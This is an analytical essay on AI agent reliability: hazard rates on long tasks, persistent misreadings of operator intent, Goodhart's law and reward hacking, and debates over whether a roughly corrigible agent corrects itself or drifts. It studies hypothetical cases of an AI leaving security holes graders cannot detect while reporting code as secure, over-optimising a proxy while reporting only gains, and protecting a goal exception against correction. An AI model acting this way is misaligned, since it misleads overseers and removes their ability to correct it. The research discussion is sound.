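Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to be better at recovering. They succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate had stayed constant over time, they would have succeeded less than 1% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

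Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It gives the chance of finishing a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is smaller. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

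A falling rate means an agent does better on long tasks than the half-life rule predicts, but worse on short ones. With k at 0.6, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, instead of the predicted 25%, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about three seconds. Hamilton's curve fits no better than METR's, and the two differ by a factor of about 20 on how long a task can be at 99% reliability. Ord accepts that such estimates are deeply uncertain.

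A more basic problem, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote, is that mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the failure rate appear to fall over time. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. An agent would succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Treated as a single curve, these figures imply that the failure rate falls from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third. The rate for each task stays constant, but the hard tasks account for a shrinking share of the successes.

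Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves, however precisely measured, can't rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The two-hour task is easier than that if the rate falls and harder if it rises.

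Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate for all five of the most capable models. In the newer release, it did so for only three of the five leading models that Zhao could test using runs launched at different times, and for none of ten when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. A rising rate might mean that errors compound, or just that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time it takes a person. The analysis also depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

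So METR's data don't settle whether the first premise is true. To see directly what happens within a task, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task they could hardly misunderstand. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn it received one word, looked up the word's number and added that number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

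The models also got worse at single steps as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With a flawless record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors. Self-conditioning violates both the first and second premises in a way that makes long tasks less reliable.

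But models trained to reason before answering were largely free of it. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a record of only wrong answers as after a record of correct ones. In a related test of adding up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, which by the simple formula is about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even large models couldn't manage more than six steps.

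Adding up numbers is very different from running a shop, but Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, such as shopping on a simulated website. They describe their results as observations about 2025 models, which further training might change. The results do show that a high error rate over long tasks isn't built into the technology, contrary to what the slide about doomed models implied. Still, nearly all of this evidence concerns whether an agent can carry out a task whose goal is clear. METR's tasks, for example, all have answers that a program can score.

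### Errors about intent persist

A misunderstanding of what the operator means carries over from one step to the next. An agent that thinks "irreversible" means "cannot be restored" will still think so at the next step. The participant's formula instead treats every error as independent, like a slip in arithmetic that the agent may well not repeat.

Two agents that each get 99% of their steps right would score equally on a test of single steps, but they can perform very differently on jobs of 100 steps. If one agent's errors are independent, it completes 37% of its jobs without error, and most of its failed jobs contain one or two wrong steps. The other agent might make errors only when it misreads the operator, which happens in 2% of its jobs and makes half the steps in those jobs wrong. It completes 98% of its jobs perfectly, but gets about 50 steps wrong in each of the rest, all in the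 same direction because they follow from the same misreading.

Persistence therefore makes failure rarer and more severe. It also changes what the length of a task means. Let q be the chance of misreading the operator each time the agent has to make a new judgement about her intent, and m the number of such judgements in the job. If they are independent, the agent succeeds with probability

(1 − q)ᵐ · (1 − ε)ⁿ,

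where ε is now the rate of ordinary slips over n steps. Moving 10,000 files under a single instruction might require one judgement about intent. Distributing a cure for ageing requires many, such as who should get it, whether they must agree, and how much alarm among governments is acceptable. With m = 5, q = 2%, n = 100 and ε = 0.1%, the agent succeeds 82% of the time. Removing every slip would raise that only to 90%, and better arithmetic can't raise it further.

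If "complexity" means the number of judgements about intent, a weaker form of the participant's argument holds. But these judgements come from one intent model, so they aren't independent. An agent that understands what its operator cares about will probably get most of them right, and one that doesn't will get several wrong together. For a given average q, this clustering makes the agent more likely to get every judgement right than the formula implies.

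Another commenter in the same discussion gave an example that fits this pattern much better than the dice do. People train an AI programmer by rewarding it for code in which they can find no security holes. Once the AI is better than they are at spotting holes, it gets the same reward for code with holes they can't see as for code with none. The AI could then leave such holes in every program it writes. More programs would mean more damage, but all of it would come from a single error that was there from the beginning.

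When one misreading causes many errors, a check's catch rate also doesn't show whether repeating the check will help. Suppose a misreading spoils 50 steps and the check catches 20% of errors. If the check has a separate 20% chance of catching the error at each wrong step, it will almost certainly catch at least one, on average at about the fifth wrong step. But if it can recognise only one misreading in five, there is an 80% chance that it will miss the errors at all 50 steps.

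There is some evidence that agents' failures tend to repeat. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. These are task failures rather than misreadings of an operator, and many will reflect tasks that were too hard. But they suggest that running an agent again, or asking several copies to vote, will remove fewer errors than it would if the errors were independent.

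When a misreading persists from step to step, a single correction can fix every later step. Suppose the agent starts with the right reading, has a 0.1% chance at each step of slipping into a wrong one, and then keeps it. Over 100 steps, it takes about 5 wrong steps on average, the same as in Ross and Bagnell's problem when the first mistake is equally likely at every step. If the operator reviews the work after every ten steps and always catches and corrects a misreading, the average falls to about 0.5. The benefit depends on what the agent does between reviews, since a review after the tenth step comes too late to prevent it from deleting a file at the third.

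## Small errors under strong optimisation and in unfamiliar situations

The same misreading can also do more damage over the same number of steps if the agent gets better at pursuing the goal it thinks it has.

Suppose the shop's manager gives her agent 100 units of server capacity to divide between the checkout page and product search. If x units go to checkout and y to search, she values the result at ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling either share adds about 0.69 to that value, and halving it subtracts the same amount. The agent's model of her intent includes only the checkout page, so it scores each split by ln x alone.

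| Checkout (x) | Search (y) | Agent's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

If the split starts at 10 and 90, an agent that can only raise checkout to 50 makes her better off and appears to understand her perfectly. A more capable agent with the same intent model raises checkout to 99.99. Its last move adds 0.01 to its own score but makes her worse off by 4.6.

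The agent's own check doesn't catch this, because it tests whether the score has risen after each change, and every time it has. If the agent reports only on the checkout page, the manager reads only about improvements.

The loss is so large because the agent keeps pursuing tiny gains and because search capacity can fall almost to zero. If the agent stopped when another unit of capacity would add less than 0.0125 to its score, it would stop at 80, leaving her with 7.38. If the provider guaranteed search at least 10 units, the agent could do no worse than 6.80. She can restore the capacity within minutes of noticing the problem, but she can't recover the lost sales.

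This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world, and the robot's objective includes only some of them. They make these assumptions:

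- The human's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the robot's score rises continuously with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The robot eventually pushes its score as high as those resources allow.
- For any level of utility u, the states that are possible and worth at least u form a compact set (one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad.
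- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, the robot eventually lowers the human's utility to u or below, however low u is. How far the omitted attribute must be able to fall depends on u.

The server example shows how the proof works. If u = 5, every split worth at least 5 to the manager gives checkout between about 1.5 and 98.5 units, so the agent's highest possible score while leaving the manager with at least 5 is about ln 98.5. But the agent can always score higher by taking a little more from search, so if it keeps improving its score, it must pass that maximum and leave the manager with less than 5. Compactness guarantees that the maximum exists, and the last assumption guarantees that the agent still has something left to take when it gets there.

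The proof doesn't depend on which attributes the designer includes or how the robot optimises. The fourth assumption typically holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website with four aims: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designers include, the system does some good at first and eventually does harm.

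I would question the third assumption first, since most agents stop long before they have used up their resources. The theorem also gives no time by which the harm must occur.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid this problem. The robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that each gain in its score is a real gain, though it is hard to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Or the human can revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most to her then. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. The shop's manager could start at 10 and 90, tell the agent to raise checkout, check again every few units and stop it at 50. But the human in this model sees the whole state of the world at each interval, and a manager who sees only the agent's report on checkout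 would have no reason to stop at 50.

### When over-optimisation is mild or severe

A wrong score doesn't always do harm, even under strong optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that overstates every option by the same amount. The score still ranks the options correctly, so optimising it harder never leads to a worse choice. The harm depends on whether the agent overrates the options it ends up favouring more than it overrates the others.

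A small error in an agent's model of what people want can make it give up the goal entirely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that reaches a valuable goal by way of a stepping stone. Suppose the goal is worth 100, but a long wait after each success means the agent can reach it only once in 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. The stepping stone is worth nothing in itself. If the agent's model mistakenly assigns it a value of 5 for every step spent there, the best plan according to that model is to stay on the stepping stone forever.

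Other work treats the problem statistically. An agent compares many plans, giving each a score equal to its true value plus an error. Strong optimisation means choosing only plans with extremely high scores. The outcome depends largely on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution has light tails if extreme values are very rare, as with people's heights, and heavy tails if they are much more common, as with people's wealth.

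Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that light-tailed errors are fairly safe. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, and true values have four times the variance of the errors, true value makes up about 80% of a very high score. As optimisation gets stronger, the score becomes almost useless for telling the best plans apart, but the true value of the chosen plan keeps rising.

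Heavy-tailed errors are much worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, plans selected for higher and higher scores end up no better on average than plans chosen at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this useless kind of over-optimisation "weak" and the harmful kind "strong". Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong kind, in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low, so selecting for higher and higher scores drives true value to its minimum.

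Small errors matter more in a more capable agent because it can compare more plans. Suppose one plan in a million has a score that is far too high. An agent that compares 100 plans has a 0.01% chance of encountering one, while an agent that compares ten million will almost certainly find several and choose one of them. If those plans are otherwise ordinary, the agent has only wasted its search, but if they score well because they sacrifice something its model of human intent leaves out, the extra searching has made a disaster more likely.

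These results describe unlimited optimisation, but developers usually stop well short of that. When they train a language model on people's ratings, they commonly penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the resulting rule, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty.

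Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a good answer, with a true value of 1, or a poor one, with a true value of 0.4. A flawed score rates the good answer 0.60 and the poor one 0.64. With λ at 1, the trained model gives the poor answer 51% of the time. With the same flawed score and λ at 0.01, the model gives the poor answer 98% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

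How much optimisation a score can bear depends on how much people have told the system. Gao and colleagues (2023) let a fixed model stand in for human judges, and found that true reward first rose with optimisation and then declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar arrangement with a 70-billion-parameter judge and smaller models trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

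√min{log M, K},

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the trained model moves from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The logarithm grows so slowly that doubling the improvement available from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion.

For an agent with an intent model, this suggests that a few more corrections from the operator justify only slightly stronger optimisation. But the experiments measure how well small models learn a large model's preferences, so they can't show what happens when the large model's judgements are wrong too.

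### Inferring goals from behaviour

An agent that learns what its operator wants by watching her also needs a model of how people act on their wants. Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones. Real people are also impatient and overconfident, and they have poor intuitions about physics. For example, the shop's manager might turn down an annual contract that would pay for itself by April because she is worried about this month's bill. An agent that assumes she plans ahead may conclude that she doesn't care about saving money.

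*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of the human has to be. Its first result is discouraging because it shows that a nearly accurate model may not be enough when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model and any set of recorded actions, one can construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose goal the agent gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible.

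The construction makes the human depart from the model at exactly the actions the agent happened to record. In one illustration, a human with certain goals gives a billion times the expected weight to actions in a tiny window around the recorded one. Hong and colleagues think this is too contrived to be likely in practice.

They then proved a much more encouraging result for behaviour that is strongly log-concave in the goal. Roughly, this rules out people whose choices reverse as their reasons get stronger. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Under this condition,

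expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the model and the human,

where c is larger if behaviour changes more sharply with the goal. Because the error is squared, reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the error itself.

Hong and colleagues tested this in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The agent had to infer the pad's position from how someone flew. The simulated pilots included some who misjudged the engine's power and some who were still learning. The team also recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the agent's model of the pilot became more like these players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

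This is good evidence for a familiar task with one unknown number. The bound is an average over situations the human encounters, so it permits large errors in other situations. It also limits the error in the inferred goal but not necessarily the harm, because, as Hong and colleagues point out, some environments amplify a small disagreement about goals into a large difference in results.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that two goals can be numerically close and still be opposites. If a second of waiting is worth −0.001 to the manager and the agent thinks it is worth +0.001, the two values differ by only 0.002, but the agent ranks every plan backwards. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume only one goal fits the data best, which is usually false, and leave the log-concavity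 condition mostly unexamined.

Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between goals by how differently they rank possible ways of acting, on a scale from 0 to 1. They obtained three negative results:

- If a person's behaviour departs even slightly from a continuous model, such as the standard noisily rational one, the model can't guarantee an error below 1.
- If the model is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, at which the two goals are nearly unrelated.
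- The same is true if it is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

A wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, but a slightly wrong discount rate can give results that are far from correct. The second finding is surprising because Skalse and Abate had presumed in an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results.

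A small error can have a large effect because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A person's goal might include a bonus of a million for entering some state and a matching penalty for leaving it. At the correct discount rate the two cancel, so they never affect what the person does. If the agent's discount rate is off by 0.001, about 1,000 is left over, which may outweigh everything else the person wants.

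Few people have goals like that. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such goals might remove some of their negative results, as long as nobody rules out the true goal by mistake. The first result also covers people who are nearly indifferent. Someone who barely prefers one option behaves much like someone who barely prefers the other, so an agent can easily get the preference backwards, but this mistake might not harm the person much. The theorems show that a good model of people comes with no general guarantee, but not that the usual error is large. The results from the ten Lunar Lander players give some reason to think it isn't.

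### Code that its graders can't judge

In the shutdown discussion, the commenter who imagined the AI programmer argued that once it can write security holes its graders can't find, the real objective of its training changes to code "with vulnerabilities that only superintelligence can notice".

That goes slightly too far, because the graders don't prefer code with hidden holes to code with none. They only leave the programmer free to trade security they can't judge for something else they reward. Suppose a login page responds in 200 milliseconds with all its safeguards, and in 150 without one whose purpose the graders don't understand. If speed counts towards the grade, the page with the hole gets the higher grade. Speed corresponds to checkout capacity here, and security corresponds to search.

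The argument therefore depends on a trade-off as well as a gap in the graders' knowledge. Both are common in software, and the gap widens as the programmer improves. The programmer's check may be no better than its code. If training has taught it that "secure" means "the graders find nothing", it can review an insecure login page and sincerely report that the page is secure.

If an attacker breaks in through the page, however, the graders learn about the missing safeguard and can lower the grade for leaving it out. This correction may be enough for a small website whose owner can restore it from a backup. It is much less reassuring if the attacker has copied the customers' records, or if the programmer has put similar holes in thousands of systems before anyone discovers the first.

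### Features of the world that nobody foresaw

Strong optimisation can lead an agent into unfamiliar situations. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. An agent may also enter an unfamiliar situation because it has learned something new about the world.

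The participant who thought a rough idea of intent too dangerous relied on this possibility. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The world has important features that people don't yet know about.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will discover some of them.
3. Some of these discoveries will affect what carrying out an ordinary order involves.
4. People have never had to say what they would mean in those circumstances, so the AI can't have learned it from them directly.
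5. A correct definition of "what they mean" would still give the right answer, but a roughly correct one may give a terrible answer.
6. The AI will act on that answer.

In the participant's deliberately strange example, an AI comes to believe that aliens are attacking it "acausally", by influencing its reasoning without physical contact. It decides that the most faithful way to carry out the request it was given is to blow up the planet to spite them. The participant added that this would almost certainly not literally happen.

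In a more ordinary case, the shop's manager tells her agent to keep customers' data inside the country. The agent discovers that the cloud provider's backup system briefly copies everything abroad, which nobody at the shop knew. She might want the site closed tonight, or she might not be very concerned and just change provider in the spring. The agent can't tell which from anything she has said.

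The first four premises seem plausible, and Skalse and Abate (2022) provide some formal support for the fifth. They showed that under any of the standard models of behaviour, a goal inferred in one environment can recommend the wrong actions after the effects of actions change. This can happen even if the model of the human is correct and the goal fits everything the person has ever done.

An error that is rare in ordinary work can also become common without any change in the agent. In the shop, the two readings of "irreversible" disagreed on 20 of 1,000 actions. If the shop moves to a new system where the two readings disagree on half of all actions, the agent's error rate in deciding whether to ask rises from 2% to 50%.

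The sixth premise is the weakest. An employee who discovered the foreign backups would call her manager. She wouldn't need to know exactly what the manager had meant to see that the manager would want to hear about them. An agent could likewise tell its operator whenever it learns something that changes its plan and that the operator evidently doesn't know. Its wrong model of intent might still lead it to dismiss the discovery as unimportant, as in the failures to ask described earlier, but that seems less likely the stranger and larger the consequence is. The argument is much stronger for an AI that acts quickly and irreversibly, and whose operator couldn't understand the discovery if told about it.

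### Keeping some doubt about the goal

An agent can limit its own optimisation by allowing that its goal may be incomplete. Suppose the agent dividing server capacity assigns probability q to search mattering as much as checkout, and probability 1 − q to only checkout mattering. It then maximises ln x + q ln y, and so gives checkout 100/(1 + q) units.

| Doubt (q) | Checkout | Search | True value |
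|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7 | 33.3 | 7.71 |
| 10% | 90.9 | 9.1 | 6.72 |
| 1% | 99.0 | 1.0 | 4.59 |
| 0 | towards 100 | towards 0 | no lower limit |

The agent is badly wrong about search in every row, but even 10% doubt preserves most of the value. Greater capability no longer makes the result worse, because the doubt gives the agent a reason to stop.

Several methods try to give agents this sort of restraint. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes that an agent learn less from rewards where its score is more likely to be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes Inverse Reward Design, a 2017 method that treats the stated goal as evidence about the intended one and takes into account the setting in which the designer stated it. If the manager asked for a faster checkout when search already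 had 90 units, her order is weak evidence of what she would want when search has one unit.

This protection fails if search isn't on the agent's list of things that might matter, because q is then zero. The agent also has to keep this doubt as it learns. Suppose the manager complains about checkout for a month and never mentions search because search is working. The agent might lower q from 10% to 1% and then take most of search's remaining capacity.

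## Whether an approximately right agent is corrected or drifts further

The shop's manager could restore the agent's doubt with one sentence about search, if something prompted her to write it. Paul Christiano argues that a good enough agent would prompt her itself. In his view, an agent with a roughly right idea of what its operator wants is in a basin of attraction, a range of imperfect starting points from which a process moves towards the intended state. If agents behave like this, small errors in their models of intent are temporary. Otherwise, the errors can grow until the agent no longer helps anyone find them.

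### Christiano's argument

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano considers an agent that acts on its operator's short-term preferences, and points out that some of these are about the agent. For example, the operator wants it to turn off when she presses the button, and she doesn't want it to lie to her. Christiano's agent turns off because the operator prefers it to, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers because the human's decision is evidence about what is good for her.

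His argument has five steps:

1. The agent acts on an approximate idea of what its operator prefers.
2. Even a rough approximation includes the fact that she would want it to get better.
3. The agent therefore helps her find its errors. When it builds a successor, it aims the successor at her preferences and not at its own distorted copy of them.
4. Each correction makes the agent better at helping with the next one.
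5. So any agent that starts close enough will end up near what she wants.

The second step needs the most support. Christiano thinks an agent that knows little else about people can still predict that they don't want to be misled. If it is considering a plan because it would deceive someone, it should easily foresee that person's objection, since recognising a deception is easier than inventing one. Such predictions should also improve as agents become more intelligent, and developers would see any failures early, in weak systems.

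Christiano contrasts this with an agent that defers to its operator only because deferring serves long-term values they share. If the agent's values differ slightly from the operator's, the two become adversaries. He expects the same problem in assistance games, because the agent's model of the human will inevitably be misspecified. He compares that situation to walking along a balance beam, and his own proposal to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where developers would have to prevent only the rare errors large enough to throw an agent out.

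He calls the essay rambling and the picture a simplification. Some seemingly small changes to a mind would still make it drift further instead of being corrected, so developers would need designs in which the likely changes are harmless. He also grants that learned corrigibility, like any learned behaviour, could fail in unfamiliar situations.

The shop's agent surely knows that the manager would want it to read "irreversible" correctly, but it doesn't know that it has misread the word. Knowing what she wants helps if it leads the agent to check its readings without first suspecting a particular word, for example by sending her a list every Monday of how it would apply each of her rules. If the agent waits until it doubts a reading, it will keep misreading "irreversible".

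### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms doubts that corrigibility will emerge by itself when developers train a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *0. CAST* (2024), which introduces his proposal for "corrigibility as singular target", he argues that developers should aim for corrigibility directly and for nothing else. The agent's only ultimate goal would be to empower its operator without manipulating her. It would do everything else, including keeping itself in working order, only as part of that goal.

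Almost any goal other than corrigibility gives an agent a reason to protect that goal. An agent that wants a shop to prosper has some reason to resist a manager who tells it to care less about sales. If developers combine such a goal with corrigibility, the agent's reasons to protect the goal may outweigh its corrigibility. An agent that wants only to be corrigible has no other goal to protect, so Harms expects one that is nearly corrigible to help its developers make it fully corrigible.

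In Harms's proposal, an approximately right agent permits corrections and points out faults it notices, but it doesn't correct itself on its own, so people have to understand and repair each fault. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs, had followed his proposal.

Seth Herd's do-what-I-mean-and-check agent relies on a looser form of the same idea, in which the operator and the agent steer together. This approach depends heavily on the operator asking about the right things.

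### A model of correction and drift

A small model can represent all of these versions and most of the objections to them. Its numbers are illustrative. Let g be the gap between the operator's intent and the agent's intent model, where 0 is a perfect match. In each round, say a week of work, new tasks and the agent's own conclusions add 0.02 to the gap, and correction removes a tenth of it:

next g = 0.9g + 0.02.

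Each round, correction removes a tenth of the gap and drift adds 0.02, so the gap stops changing at 0.2. The distance from 0.2 halves about every seven rounds, whichever side the agent starts on, so an agent that starts at 0.29 improves while one that starts with no gap gets worse. This is a basin of attraction, but the agent settles at a permanent error equal to the drift divided by the rate of correction.

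Correction depends on the agent asking the questions that expose the gap between its idea of human intent and what people actually intend. Suppose it stops asking them once the gap exceeds 0.3. Nothing then removes the gap, and it grows by 0.02 every round.

| Share of the gap that correction removes | Gap at the start | Gap after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0 | 0.19 |
| A tenth | 0.29 | 0.20 |
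| A tenth | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| A twentieth | 0.20 | 0.62 |

An agent whose gap has settled at 0.2 might see it jump to 0.29 when developers retrain the agent, but the gap would then shrink again. A jump to 0.35 would end correction permanently. In the last row, correction stops without a jump. Correction is weaker there, and the gap would settle at 0.4 if correction continued, but it passes 0.3 in the fourteenth round.

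In another discussion of the basin, a commenter compared it to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. The probe reprograms itself when it receives the right message, and the people on the ground can also change which programming language it accepts. If they choose an awkward language, the next change will be hard. If they send instructions that don't work, the probe stops responding to all later signals.

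The arithmetic doesn't show which side is right. People who accept Christiano's argument think the limit is far away and ordinary changes won't push an agent past it. Critics think the limit is closer than it looks, or that correction misses part of the gap.

### The supervisor's best friend

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, described how an agent could cross the limit while trying to be helpful. In his story, an AI has an instinct to adopt its supervisor's attitudes towards people and things. It reads psychology to understand her better and realises how much she loves her best friend. It then reads a book arguing that when she empathises with her friend, her brain contains a small shadow of the friend. The AI begins to care about the friend for the friend's own sake.

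The AI then considers what it would do if the supervisor ever tried to hurt her friend, and decides to help her in everything except that. The exception will probably never come up, but the AI now has something to protect from the person who is supposed to correct it. The exception arose because the AI studied her and came to share her attitudes, as its developers wanted, not because anyone gave it a bad goal.

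Byrnes admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike mind, and said the argument for the basin seemed to rest on a similar story. In his shorter example, an AI's goal is to do whatever its supervisor wants, except cause the extinction of the Amazonian frogs. The AI might seem more than 99.9% corrigible, since hardly any order would involve the frogs, but it would work against anyone who tried to remove the exception.

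The frog example shows a weakness in the model above. If g measures the share of orders the agent would get wrong, this AI has a gap below 0.001, but it is already too late for people to correct it. We can't judge how willing an agent is to let people change it by the share of orders it obeys. Byrnes accepted that Christiano's argument would be true under some definition of "95% corrigible", and thought that finding that definition would be extremely useful.

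His general worry was that learning can change a mind in so many ways that an agent watching itself for drift might miss some. If there are 1,000 independent ways to drift and the agent has a 99.9% chance of correcting each, it has only a 37% chance of correcting them all.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that a long list of conditions isn't improbable if a single reason makes them all hold. One plus one doesn't equal three, four, or any of infinitely many other numbers, and one proof rules them all out. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, but Shah still has unbroken glasses at home because he chooses how to handle them. An intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible would likewise avoid changes that would end its corrigibility. Shah contrasted a toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain with an adult who knows what the buttons do.

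Byrnes answered that an agent can't know how a thought will change it until it has had the thought, and by then it may not want to go back. He cares about reducing suffering, but he said he wouldn't know how to guarantee that he would still care in ten years, even with full access to his own brain. An AI might eventually become able to keep its goals stable, but he wanted to know whether that would happen before it became dangerous.

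Shah thought this was a problem for agents with any goal, so he saw no special reason to be pessimistic about corrigibility. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general, but he had understood that the basin of attraction was supposed to solve it.

Shah is right that the probabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied. If there is an 80% chance that one motive protects the agent against every kind of drift, the agent is at least 80% likely to be safe however many kinds there are. But the motive works only on changes the agent recognises as drift. An agent with a wrong intent model may see a harmful change as an improvement in its understanding of the operator, and the same mistake could let many such changes through.

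Another participant separated two claims that Christiano's picture combines. The first is that a corrigible agent will notice and repair its own drift, and the second is that a partly corrigible agent will help people complete an imperfect definition of corrigibility. Shah's reply mainly supports the first. The participant found the second less plausible, because there could be many reasonable-looking definitions that don't lead an agent to repair them. The exception for the frogs is an example of such a definition.

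### Drift through memory and successive versions

Byrnes's AI drifts by reflecting on what it learns. Herd worried about lasting memory, which can make such drift permanent even if every conclusion the agent saves seems reasonable at the time.

Suppose the shop's agent is 60% confident that "irreversible" means "cannot be restored", and writes a note saying this is probably what the manager means. A week later it reads the note. If it treats the note as new evidence from a source that is right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule raises its confidence to 69%. If it writes another note each week and treats each one the same way, it is 92% confident by the sixth week, after five notes, although the manager has told it nothing. If its rule is to ask when it is less than 90% sure, it would have asked in the first five weeks but not in the sixth.

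A designer could have the agent record the evidence behind each note. The agent would then see that all five notes rest on the same old email. This helps less when the agent reaches a conclusion by reasoning, as Byrnes's AI did, because the reasoning may seem just as convincing when the agent rereads it.

Errors can also pass from one version of an agent to the next. Suppose each new version learns what the operator wants by copying the version before it, and each copy adds an error of 0.02. If the errors all point the same way, the thirtieth copy is off by 0.6, but it would be off by only 0.02 if each version learned directly from the operator. A commenter on a later post by Wei Dai considered this the great strength of Christiano's idea, because a long chain of successors would have to misunderstand the same person repeatedly in the same way to go wrong.

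This advantage disappears if each version learns about the operator from records that the previous version selected or labelled. Each version is then a copy of a copy again, even though every version is trying to find out what she wants. Developers can check whether new versions get information directly from the operator more easily than they can check what an agent has concluded about her.

### Whether the operator would converge

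When an agent goes back to its operator for correction, the result depends on the operator's own judgment. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai argues that a human and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose values may also be distorted. The human may give too much weight to the ideology of the day, avoid arguments against her moral beliefs, or surround herself with advisers who agree with her, as many powerful people do. She may also make innocent mistakes about things that only advanced AI makes possible, such as modifying her own mind or reading messages that an AI has optimised to persuade her.

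If a person's stated wishes reflect distorted values, an AI that corrects itself towards those wishes would approach the distorted values. Concluding that the result is safe requires a second basin of attraction, around what she would want if she were not mistaken. But if that basin exists, an AI that learned human values directly and got them slightly wrong might also correct itself. That would weaken Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility to direct value learning.

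One reply was that the second basin probably exists if people are careful enough, though it may be very narrow in some directions. An AI could try to work out values the way people do, using its best current standards to look for mistakes in its reasoning. If it started close enough to us, it might remove mistakes faster than it made them. Wei Dai asked how likely humanity was to be this careful, given that by his generous estimate only about three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophy in relation to AI risk.

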